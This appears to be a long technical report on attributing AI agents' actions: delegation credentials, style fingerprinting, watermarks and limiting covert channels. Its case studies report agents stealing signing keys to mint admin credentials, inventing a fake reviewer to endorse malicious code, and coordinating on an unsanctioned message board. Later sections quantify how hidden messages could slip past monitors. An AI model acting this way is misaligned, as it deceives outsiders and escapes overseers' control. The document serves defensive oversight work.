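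When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's credential should show where its authority came from. The simplest way to do this is with a chain of signatures. Dana signs a credential for the main run, the main run's key signs one for the subagent, and each credential contains a hash of the one above it. A service can then follow the signatures back to Dana without asking her firm.

The chain can't be trusted if an agent can get the keys. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package repository used to sign access tokens, and issued themselves administrator credentials. Six days later, agents running a different model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and did the same. Anyone with such a key can create any identity the repository recognises, so log entries made under those identities are weak evidence of who acted.

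The run's own key should therefore stay in a separate signing service like the one proposed in *Agent Authenticator*, preferably with hardware protection. The service should check each request against the run's permissions before signing. The agent can still request harmful actions that its permissions allow, but it can't copy the key, lend it to another agent or use it after the run ends.

Finally, the operator must be able to revoke one run's credential without stopping the others. Revoking a main run's credential should also disable its subagents. Some services check a credential's signature and expiry date but not whether it has been revoked. If credentials last 15 minutes, a revoked run can keep using such a service for at most 15 minutes.

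The operator also has to revoke whatever the run created. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, and revoking the agents' original credentials might not have disabled any of them. Dana's firm would likewise have to cancel the access token separately.

### One person, one agent and two subagents

Suppose Dana asks an agent to upgrade a payment library. The main run, R1, starts two subagents. R2 changes the code, and R3 reports problems to the library's maintainers by opening tickets on their website.

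| Credential | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Dana | Dana, through R1 | Dana, through R1 |
| Permissions | Edit the branch "upgrade"; open tickets | Edit the branch "upgrade" | Open tickets |
| Valid | 14:00–15:00 | 14:05–14:20 | 14:05–14:20 |
| Run's public key | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ |
| Key that signs it | Dana's | R1's | R1's |

The credentials for R1 and R2 are

C₁ = Sign(k₀; R1, K₁, P₁, T₁)

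C₂ = Sign(k₁; R2, K₂, P₂, T₂, H(C₁))

where k₀ is Dana's private key, k₁ is R1's private key, P is the set of permissions, T is the expiry time and H is a hash function. The credential for R3 has the same form as the one for R2. When R2 asks the code host to accept a commit, it presents both credentials and a request signed with its own key. The code host checks all three signatures. It also checks that P₂ contains nothing that P₁ lacks, that T₂ is no later than T₁, and that neither credential has expired.

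The log entries then need to contain the following.

| Event | Who records it | Contents of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00, R1 starts | Dana's firm | Dana's exact request, the model and its settings, C₁ |
| 14:05, R2 and R3 start | Dana's firm | R1 as the parent, the exact instructions R1 gave each subagent, their models and settings, C₂ and C₃ |
| 14:09, R2 makes a commit | Code host | R2, the commit identifier, the signed request, the hash of C₂ |
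| 14:11, R3 opens ticket 512 | Maintainers' website | R3, the ticket number, the signed request, the hash of C₃ |
| 14:13, R3 tries to edit the code | Code host | R3, the edit it requested, the refusal and the reason |

If the maintainers complain about ticket 512, Dana's firm can look up R3 and trace it through its parent, R1, to Dana. If all three runs had used deploy-bot, the website's entry would show only that deploy-bot opened a ticket, and the code host would have accepted the edit at 14:13.

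The instructions to the subagents are easy to leave out of the log, but they can explain a failure, as the weakened handover did in OpenAI's October case with GPT-6 Astra. The instructions also help if R2 persuades R3 to open a ticket on its behalf. The signature would correctly identify R3 as the run that acted, but only the messages between the runs would show that R2 had persuaded it to.

Comparing permissions is not enough when they involve a quantity. If Dana lets R1 spend $100 and R1 passes the full amount to each of its two subagents, each credential is valid on its own, but together they allow $200. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving each amount against a shared limit before issuing a single-use credential.

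The chain shows who delegated the work, but the firm still has to decide who answers for it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes rules for managing machine identities, including that every AI identity have a designated human owner who is accountable for it, not just listed in a field. For R1, the owner is obviously Dana. A job scheduled to start runs at night also needs an owner, and the firm has to choose a new owner if that person leaves.

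Asking Dana to approve every step would not make her much more accountable. NIST points out that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The log would then contain her approval of an action she never considered.

### Standards in use and standards in draft

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. They compare these to the identifier of a particular Boeing 747, which singles out that aircraft and leads to information about other 747s. Anyone who deals with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about the system behind it. The identifier links an instance to its model well, but it does not by itself show that a person authorised a particular action.

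South, Chan and colleagues propose a delegation credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions, information about the user, and signatures that a service can check. It extends OAuth 2.0, the usual way to let one program use an account on another service, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about the user's identity. They also want agents to authenticate each other. In their example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim. Without mutual authentication, a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims.

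Workload identity comes from cloud computing, where a workload is a running program. The SPIFFE framework gives each workload a cryptographic identity, and its companion software, SPIRE, checks what the workload is before issuing one. An operator that treats each agent run as a separate workload can use these existing tools to give every run its own identity. That identity covers the program but not the person who started it, so the operator has to link the two.

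| Approach | What it identifies | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect | The user and the program the user authorised | In wide use |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | A running program | Available |
| *IDs for AI Systems* | One instance of an AI system | Research proposal |
| South and colleagues' delegation credential | The person, the agent and its permissions | Research proposal |
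| WIMSE and Transaction Tokens | Programs, and the authority they pass along a chain of calls | Drafts |
| Agent credentials from FIDO, an industry group for secure login | An agent tied to a consumer's identity | Early work |

WIMSE and Transaction Tokens come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Of these, Transaction Tokens come closest to what is needed in Dana's example, because they are meant to carry the context of an authorisation through people and agents and to narrow it at each step.

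According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, and returns a receipt. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. A mandate for one purchase is better evidence than a general permission to shop, because the user can't easily deny having agreed to the terms of that purchase.

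NIST's own project is still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In mid-November, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as soliciting comments. The centre had released a summary of the responses but not yet a draft project description.

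The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that it was too early to know whether identity systems for agents would work at scale. That still seems right for agents that use services run by strangers. A single company has less reason to wait, since it can combine SPIFFE, OAuth and short-lived tokens today and record the chain of delegation in its own format. GitHub's signed agent commits show that a simple version already works inside one product.

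### Agents that signed their own messages

Like the investigators, the agents on OpenAI's unsanctioned message board could not be sure which agent had written a post. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. A different agent noted in its reasoning that "names can be posted by anyone."

An agent calling itself CDA23 then posted a public key next to its name and signed a message. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra believe it mainly wanted agents to be able to prove their identity when telling others to hold, proceed or stop. Another agent copied the idea and planned to sign only high-stakes messages. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and agents had sent 429 signed messages. That is under 1% of the roughly 63,000 messages on the board that week, not counting files, but signing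 began only on the last day.

A valid signature proves that the signer held the private key matching the posted public key, and that nobody has changed the message since. As long as the key stays private, messages signed with it have a common source. An investigator could therefore group messages by key, and a single transcript showing a run creating the key would help attribute every message in that group.

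The signature does not prove who the source is. Nobody outside the board vouched for the link between a name and a key, so an agent could claim any unused name. The investigators never found the run behind CDA23. It was missing from the first set of transcripts they received, and they had no time to look for it in the larger set.

The scheme also left the keys with the agents. An agent that creates its own key can give a copy to another agent, and the same signature then covers two runs. Someone can also repost an old signed order to proceed, unless the order includes a time or serial number that readers check. Readers also did not always verify signatures. One agent wondered whether to verify one, went ahead without doing so, and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authority.

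An operator's credential system can use the same mathematics, but it gives stronger evidence because the operator ties each key to a run before the run begins and the agent never holds the key.

### When the credential points to the wrong party

A stolen credential leads investigators to its owner. Log entries made with the 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found on 10 July would point to users who had nothing to do with the attack. Short lifetimes and proof of possession would have made the credentials much less useful, but Hugging Face would have had to require them, since OpenAI could not have imposed them on another company's accounts.

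Attribution can also stop at an intermediary service. OpenAI reports that its agents took over a program run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and sent requests through it. To the services that received them, the requests appeared to come from the customer's program. A signed chain would help if an honest intermediary passed it on, but if the intermediary has been hijacked, investigators need its own records and have to match them with evidence from other organisations.

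The hardest case is an operator who doesn't want anyone to identify the agent. Someone who runs an open model on a rented machine can leave out the credentials or give the agent a person's password. NIST says companies may struggle to tell such an agent from a human customer, and Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources out of the project's initial scope. A service can refuse or limit agents without credentials, but this doesn't stop an agent that passes for a person. Investigators would then have to rely on weaker clues, such as writing style and behaviour.

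Agent identity is therefore most reliable among operators who are willing to use it. It is still useful to a company whose own agents may be trying to hide what they did, because the company wants to know which agent acted and controls the credentials.

### The privacy objection

If every agent had to carry an identity traceable to a person, services could track that person from site to site. Someone who asked an agent about an illness or a trade union would leave a signed trace at every site the agent visited. People without suitable documents might be unable to use agents, and whoever issued the identities would have a record of everyone's agents.

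Careful design can solve part of this problem. A credential can contain a different random identifier for each service, and the issuer can keep the list that connects identifiers to people. A service that is harmed reports the identifier, and the issuer looks up the person under agreed rules or a court order. South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and private life. They also discuss personhood credentials, which can show that a real person is behind an account without revealing who it is. However, the issuer can still connect a person's identifiers across services, so people have to trust it not to.

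It would be better to require identity only for some actions. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, identifiers are most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect, such as when it makes financial transactions or contacts real people. An agent that only reads public web pages would rarely need one. Requiring identity for payments, new accounts and changes to other people's systems would cover most of the actions investigators care about, though an agent could still do harm with information it had gathered anonymously.

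The objection is much weaker inside Dana's firm, which already knows which employee starts each run. The code host can verify the chain without her name, using a staff identifier that only the firm can look up.

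## Telling an agent's work from a person's

When an agent uses a person's credentials, or has none that identify it, investigators must rely on its work and behaviour. They may want to know whether a person or an agent acted, which model it was, and who operated it, but evidence that helps answer one of these questions often helps little with the others. Posts that arrive faster than anyone can type suggest that software sent them, but it could be any company's software. Even when the wording is typical of a particular coding agent, thousands of customers may use that agent.

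Responsibility depends mostly on the operator. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people have to answer for agents because people create them and give them tasks.

### The invented reviewer

In July 2026, an agent being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, posed as several people at once. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

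In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, apparently because it mistook the project for part of its task. It researched the maintainers and contacted them under invented names. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it. Using a second account, the agent then claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Willison's blog (2026), which quotes AISI's technical report, reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning that shows it timed this endorsement to look independent. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

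AISI discovered this through a security alert, not by analysing the agent's writing. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change to the project, and ended all the runs within an hour.

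The two accounts looked to other GitHub users like two people who agreed with each other. AISI could connect them because it had the transcript. Later agents also found and reused accounts that the agent had left behind, so the activity on one account could come from several runs.

AISI is cautious about what the agent intended. It can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and some tasks had faulty instructions that made them look impossible without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agent not to deceive people outside the test. But the maintainer had to deal with a false reviewer whatever the agent believed.

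### What pull requests reveal

The most detailed evidence on recognising agents from their work comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, submitted with a title and description for the maintainers to review. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, analysed 33,580 of them from five coding agents. He trained a classifier on 41 features, such as the length of commit messages and the number of files changed, and it identified the agents with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines two measures:

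F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of the classifier's attributions to an agent that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of that agent's pull requests that the classifier attributes to it. For Claude Code, precision was 82% and recall 57%, which gives an F1 of 67%.

The study included no human pull requests, so the 97.2% figure applies only to telling the five agents apart. A classifier whose only labels are those five agents will assign Dana's work to one of them.

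*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added 6,618 pull requests that the dataset labels as human. On a sample with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, its new system distinguished the two with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. Differences between projects could account for some of this performance, because the human pull requests came from more popular projects. When the study used only the 810 projects that contained both agent and human pull requests, and tested the system on projects not used in training, the F1 from titles and descriptions was 0.81.

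The code was much less useful, with a score of 0.65 on its own. Earlier research on human programmers found the opposite, that code style reveals the most about who wrote the code. Ghaleb suggests that agents produce similar, conventional code but describe it differently.

This is a serious limitation for attribution, because a system that relies on the description mainly detects who wrote the description. It may well flag Dana for code she wrote herself if a model summarised it, and miss an agent's code if Dana described it in her own words.

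Ghaleb measured accuracy with F1 rather than a false-positive rate, but another of his results gives a rough idea of that rate. One version of the system rated 693 of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human, or 10.5%, as more likely than not to be an agent's work. These would all be false positives if the labels were all correct, but at least 334 of the 6,618 contain explicit signs of an AI tool, such as a "Generated with" line, including about 130 of the 693. The other 560 or so could be either undeclared agent work or false positives.

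Reading them doesn't settle the matter either. Ghaleb read the 40 with the highest scores and found that 14 openly disclosed an AI tool. Another 16 had only a structured layout and commit style typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. Work by a person who likes tidy headings and checklists would look much the same as those 16.

The two papers also disagree about what some agents' work looks like, although they use the same agent data. In the first, Ghaleb concluded that Codex writes unusually detailed commit messages, because the classifier relied heavily on whether messages ran over several lines. In the second, he checked the direction of the difference and found that Codex's messages are unusually short, with a median of 35 characters. The first paper also gives heavy use of bullet points as a sign of Cursor, but the second paper shows that Cursor uses fewer than the other agents.

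### Labels, later work and new agents

Users can often remove an agent's label, so Ghaleb tested how much recognizing an agent depends on it. He deleted credit lines, links to the tools, standard templates and mentions of the tools' names. The table gives F1 scores for identifying each agent from the remaining text of its descriptions and commit messages.

| Agent | Pull requests | F1 with labels | F1 without labels |
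|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

A classifier can identify Codex and Copilot from their habits almost as well as from their labels. For example, 97% of Copilot's pull requests open with a commit called "Initial plan". Claude Code's score falls sharply without labels, but its score with them wasn't a fair test, because the dataset uses the label to identify Claude Code's work and a classifier that can read it has been given part of the answer.

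If a commit has an AI agent's label, an AI tool was probably involved, since people rarely have a reason to add one falsely. But the label can name the wrong agent, or only one of several. Eleven of Cursor's pull requests contain Claude Code's label, probably because both agents worked on them.

Agents also change over time. When Ghaleb trained the system on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested it on the rest, the average score, weighted by the number of pull requests, fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. But Devin's score fell to 0.71, Cursor's to 0.65 and Claude Code's to 0.43. The data covers about seven months and ends in July 2025, so the agents have had more than a year to change since.

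For an agent that was not in the training data, the system can only flag the work as unfamiliar. Ghaleb tested this by leaving out one agent at a time. On average, the system had an 84% chance of rating a random pull request from the missing agent as less familiar than one from a known agent, compared with 50% for guessing. He considers this good enough to choose cases for review but not to decide who wrote something. Even when the system was given ten examples from the new agent, its F1 for that agent was only 0.55.

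These tests also identify a product, not the model inside it. Cursor, for instance, lets users choose between models from several companies.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer builds into its output. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens into halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured tokens.

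In ordinary text of *n* tokens, about half would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √n / 2. If a text contains *g* favoured tokens, its distance from chance is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose a description has 200 tokens, of which 130 are favoured. Then z is about 4.2, and a score at least that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 90,000 texts. The tester can calculate that false-positive rate directly, which is an advantage over a style classifier, whose error rate has to be estimated from reliably labelled examples.

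Editing weakens the mark. If someone rewords the description, replacing 60% of the tokens, the expected number of favoured tokens falls to about 112 and z falls to 1.7. About one ordinary text in 22 would score that high by chance.

Short texts are a problem even without editing. A typical Codex commit message is 35 characters long, or perhaps eight tokens. In a message written by a person, all eight would be favoured by chance one time in 256, so 9,900 such messages would produce about 39 false matches. Code also leaves the model fewer choices of token than prose does, because changing a token can break the program.

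Watermarks help only if the developer uses one and somebody with the key is willing to test the text. A person who runs an open model can leave the watermark out. A match links the text to a model but not to a user. A paragraph that a person wrote and then asked a model to polish could also carry the same mark as one that an agent wrote by itself.

### Timing, habits and account history

Timing can show that software acted, but not that a person did. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, which Fortune (2026) describes as a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. According to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*, relaying a Reuters report, they made more than 15,000 edits, and many of the messages seemed to come from agents working at extremely high speed. Nobody types that fast, though a person could have written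 a script to post the messages. A normal pace doesn't rule out an agent, because an agent can wait, as AISI's agent did before posting its false endorsement.

An agent's working habits last longer than labels because they come from its design and weren't added to identify it. Copilot's opening commit is one example. The order in which an agent searches files, runs tests and retries failed commands could be another, but only someone with a log of the commands can see it. Ghaleb mentions a separate study that identifies coding agents from their encrypted network traffic, which a company could do on its own network but an outside maintainer could not. Because many customers use the same product, its habits are little help in identifying the operator.

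Account history is most useful for detecting invented people. AISI's agent created its accounts during the test, and an agent can't change GitHub's record of when an account was created. A reviewer whose account is a day old and has only endorsed one change deserves suspicion. But honest newcomers also have short histories, and an agent may use a stolen account that looks established, as one did during the attack on Hugging Face.

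### Working out who operated the agents

About half of the names on DseWiki, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. These names were a weak clue to who operated the agents, since anybody can post under such a name. The clue became much more useful when OpenAI publicly confirmed that the agents were its own.

That confirmation also helped with other cases. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found tens of thousands of requests that seemed to come from agents, including attempts to hack three public data providers. They linked two of the attempts to the DseWiki agents by shared targets, tactics and timing. Much of the related activity also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki.

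Cable and colleagues did not claim the same link for the third attempt, which targeted a digital library at the University of New Mexico. They were also less confident about a set of simpler requests from November 2025. These differences in confidence seem right. Similar behaviour can show that two sets of activity probably share a source, but investigators can name that source only if they already know who was behind one of them. Here they relied on OpenAI's own statement, and an operator who denied everything would have been much harder to identify.

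Another investigation shows how missing records limit this method. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) at the digital forensics firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours examining reported OpenAI agent activity between March and September, using only public data. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the activity involved 55 websites and that most of the data collected was public. Some of the agents' methods left records erased or inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

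Several news reports presented this as agents covering their tracks, but the firm could not determine whether the agents did so deliberately, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, which relays the firm's comments to the Financial Times, says the behaviour may instead have resulted from the constraints of a test exercise. An agent with restricted web access may use whatever outside service works, including one that keeps poor records. The public evidence supports the claim that records are missing, but not that the agents meant to hide anything.

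### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the work it flags in use. Suppose a company has 10,000 commits from human accounts, of which 100 are undeclared agent work. Its detector flags 90% of the agents' commits and 5% of the commits people wrote. It therefore flags 90 agent commits and 495 human ones, so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

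| | Agent's work | Person's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. In general, the share is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate, the share of all commits that are agents' work. On a test set with equal numbers of each kind, the same detector would be right in about 95% of its flags. Nothing about the detector has changed, but people's commits outnumber the agents' by 99 to one in the company and are only half of the test set.

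At a false-positive rate of 10.5%, which is AgenTag's figure if every human label is correct, the company would get about 1,130 flags, and only 8% would be right. At a rate of 0.5% and the same sensitivity, it would get about 140 flags, and 64% would be right. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more of the agents' work.

The base rate is often a guess. At a company where most developers use agents without declaring them, most flags could well be right. A company should try to estimate the rate first, for example by asking a random sample of developers about specific commits and promising not to punish them for their answers.

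Even 15% is useful for choosing which commits to check, since a flagged commit is about 15 times as likely as a random one to be an agent's work, but it is far too low to justify accusing someone.

### Imitation, and facts an agent can't choose

All these figures come from agents that weren't trying to pass for anyone. Ghaleb removed their labels afterwards, but he did not have any of them write like Dana. He acknowledges that a determined adversary who imitated human style could lower the accuracy further.

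Style is weak evidence against such an agent because the agent chooses every word that the detector measures. If imitation reduced the detector's sensitivity to 5%, the same as its false-positive rate, the detector would flag 500 of the 10,000 commits and be right about five of them, which is no better than picking commits at random. Imitation can also lead investigators to suspect an innocent person. If the agent copies Dana's habits well, its commits will closely match her earlier work.

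Better evidence comes from facts the agent can't choose. One source is a device-bound login, in which the private key never leaves a physical device such as a security key or a chip in Dana's laptop. An agent running on a rented server can't log in as Dana even if it has stolen her password. If the device also requires a touch for each commit, somebody has to be physically present to approve each one.

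Touching the key doesn't show who wrote the change, though. Dana might approve an agent's commit without reading it. If she touches the key only when she logs in, an agent on her laptop can keep working in her session for the rest of the day. The login record is therefore good evidence against a remote impostor, but much weaker evidence against an agent on her own machine.

In that second case, it helps for a colleague to ask Dana face to face whether she made the change and have her explain it. If she says she has never seen it, the investigators know to look for a run or an intruder. Her answer may be wrong or dishonest, but the agent can't give it for her. A video call is less reliable because software can imitate faces and voices.

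The maintainers of an open-source project can't meet everyone who proposes a change, and they would lose many honest contributors if they tried. But they could count approvals only from people whom an existing maintainer has met. An approval from the invented reviewer in AISI's test would then not have counted, however convincing its posts were. This rule would be a fairly small burden, because strangers could still submit code and comment on it.

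The company in the example could combine the two kinds of evidence by using the detector to choose which commits to check, then comparing those commits with login records and asking the developers about them. It should also check a random sample of the commits that the detector passed, because otherwise it will miss agents that imitate people well.

### The harm of a false accusation

The 495 false flags in the example all fall on people who did their own work. If 200 developers had made 50 commits each and the errors were independent, an honest developer would have a

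1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

chance of getting at least one. A manager who treated a single flag as proof of misconduct could end up accusing nearly the whole department.

The errors would probably cluster on the same people, which is worse for them. Someone who always uses a template or writes very regular descriptions could be flagged repeatedly, and the flags would look like stronger evidence even though they repeated the same mistake. Someone writing in a second language may have a model correct their English, which could trigger a detector that relies mainly on descriptions.

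An accusation can get an employee fired or a volunteer removed from a project. It is also hard to disprove, as in the dispute over the media player change, because people rarely keep evidence that they typed something themselves.

A company should therefore not punish anyone based on a detector's score. It should tell the person which commit is in question and what the evidence is, and let them explain the change or show earlier drafts. Someone other than the person who raised the suspicion should make the decision. The company should also record how each case turns out, to learn the detector's false-positive rate on its own staff.

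If developers expect to be punished for using an agent, they have a reason to remove its label, and the company loses one of its easiest sources of evidence. The company would do better to allow declared use wherever it can and penalize only concealment that it can establish from stronger records.

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and blame an agent for something a person did. An employee who leaked a file might claim that a coding agent on the same laptop sent it. Agent-like wording in the accompanying message would not prove the claim. The company would need the agent's transcript and the operating system's log to find out whether any run had opened the file.

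## Finding and limiting hidden communication

An operator can attribute every action to the right run and still not know why the run took it. The run may have acted on a message from another run, like the one hidden in Dana's caching note. How investigators can find such a message depends on which channel it passes through and what it looks like.

An unwatched channel carries readable messages in a place where nobody looks. A covert channel, in the narrow sense, carries them through something people don't regard as a message, such as how long a job takes. Steganography hides them inside content that people do read but that looks innocent. These categories overlap, since even a plain-text channel is covert in the broad sense if nobody permitted it, but they call for different detection work. Finding an unwatched channel mostly requires looking in the places nobody checks, while finding a covert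 one requires working out which side effects one agent can cause and another can observe. Steganography is hard to detect by reading, because a monitor can read every word and see nothing wrong.

### A message board in plain sight

OpenAI's agents used an unwatched board to plan the attack on Hugging Face. They left their notes in the shared package repository, in abbreviated English, and did not try to disguise them.

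OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May. An agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the board.

People at OpenAI saw the board at least twice before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using it and noticed the forbidden internet access. Responders following up the 27 June security alert recognised that agents were using the repository as an improvised message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. When the repository failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or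 understand what the communication meant.

So the information existed, but it did not reach anyone who treated it as serious. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Its monitoring of agents' reasoning had also focused on internal coding agents rather than research workloads. Another reason may be that network scanning looks normal in a hacking test. Responders checking for an intruder will be reassured to learn that the activity came from one of the company's own evaluations, even though runs that should have been isolated were working together.

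Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists both sightings among the signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI's rebuilt repository came online on 6 July without the old messages, but agents had a new board two days later. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the first board existed. In one of its training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of communicating without authorisation, which would explain why closing one channel did little to reduce the agents' tendency to look for another.

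An operator could probably have spotted the July board without reading its contents. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra worked from a copy of the part of the repository that held the board. It contained about 20 million entries, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files. On an initial inspection, fewer than 5% of the other entries looked like ordinary use of a package repository, and most seemed to come from agents cheating on their tasks. The copy was incomplete because agents also exchanged material elsewhere in the repository and through outside services, but the investigators think those channels carried only a small share.

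OpenAI is now writing rules that make unauthorised coordination between runs a reason to escalate. It also says its current monitoring of reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents discussed the board openly in their reasoning, but the claim is retrospective and doesn't cover agents that leave such coordination out of their reasoning.

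### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem dates from the era of shared mainframes. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to confine a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. He had in mind a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The customer generally can't tell if the program leaks the data, because it still returns the right answer.

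Lampson distinguished three ways a program can leak information. It can write to storage that another program reads later. It can misuse a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services, or use what he called a covert channel, which is something not intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is. In his terms, OpenAI's message board was storage. Later writers usually count both storage and timing effects as covert channels.

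Fixing bugs doesn't remove covert channels. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on secure computer design, describes them as typically side effects of trusted software that is working properly. OpenAI's package repository had such a side effect before any agent wrote a message in July. Each agent could see which packages the others had fetched, so it could tell that other agents were present.

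Lampson proposed listing every channel and blocking each one, but he doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity. Operators therefore also need to limit how much information the remaining channels can carry.

### A budget of bits

Channel capacity is the most information that a channel can reliably carry. If a receiver can tell apart *k* versions of an action, each action carries at most log₂ *k* bits, and an agent that takes *r* actions an hour can send at most

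C = r × log₂ k

bits an hour. Suppose an agent at Dana's firm publishes status files that other agents can see. It may publish 60 an hour and choose each name from 1,024 possibilities, which gives it 10 bits per file. The firm can shrink this budget by fixing the name and allowing only four status values, by limiting the number of files, or by hiding the files from other agents.

| Rule | Bits per hour | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
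|---|---|---|
| Free choice of name, 60 files an hour | 600 | 26 minutes |
| Four status values, 60 files an hour | 120 | About 2 hours |
| Four status values, 6 files an hour | 12 | About 21 hours |
| No other agent can see the files | 0 | Never, by this route |

These figures ignore timing. With six files an hour, the agent has a ten-minute slot for each one. If other agents can see the second at which a file appears, the choice among 600 seconds can carry another 9.2 bits, more than four times what the status value carries. The firm can prevent this by having a separate program publish the file at fixed times, whether or not the status has changed, but updates may then arrive up to ten minutes late.

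Random interference also reduces capacity. If it flips each bit with probability *p*, a bit can carry only

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At *p* = 11%, this is about half a bit. Corrupting one bit in nine brings a modest gain, because an agent can compensate by repeating itself.

A low limit on hidden communication protects large secrets much better than it prevents coordination. At 12 bits an hour, an agent can hardly leak a database, but in an hour it can tell a receiver which of 4,096 plans to use if the receiver already knows the list, and it needs only one bit to signal "start now".

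Free text can hide by far the most data. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a message of *n* tokens has a hidden capacity proportional to *n* × H(X), where H(X) measures how unpredictable each token is, given the legitimate task. The survey puts H(X) at several bits per token for typical messages between agents. Even at two bits per token, a 500-token progress report could hide 1,000 bits, almost four of the keys in the table. A form with five fields and four options in each could hide only ten bits. These are upper limits, and an agent may hide far less, but they show why two agents that only need to exchange a status shouldn't do so in prose.

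### The prisoners' problem and Cachin's measure

When agents do need to write prose, the operator is like the warden in a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. As *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) explains, two prisoners communicate over a channel that the warden monitors, so they have to hide their secret in messages that look innocent. Encryption alone doesn't help them, because an encrypted letter would arouse suspicion.

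Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent writer produces message *x*, and P_S(x) the probability that a writer with something to hide produces it. The relative entropy between them is

e = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

summed over all messages that an innocent writer might produce. It is zero if the two writers produce every message equally often, and it grows as their habits diverge.

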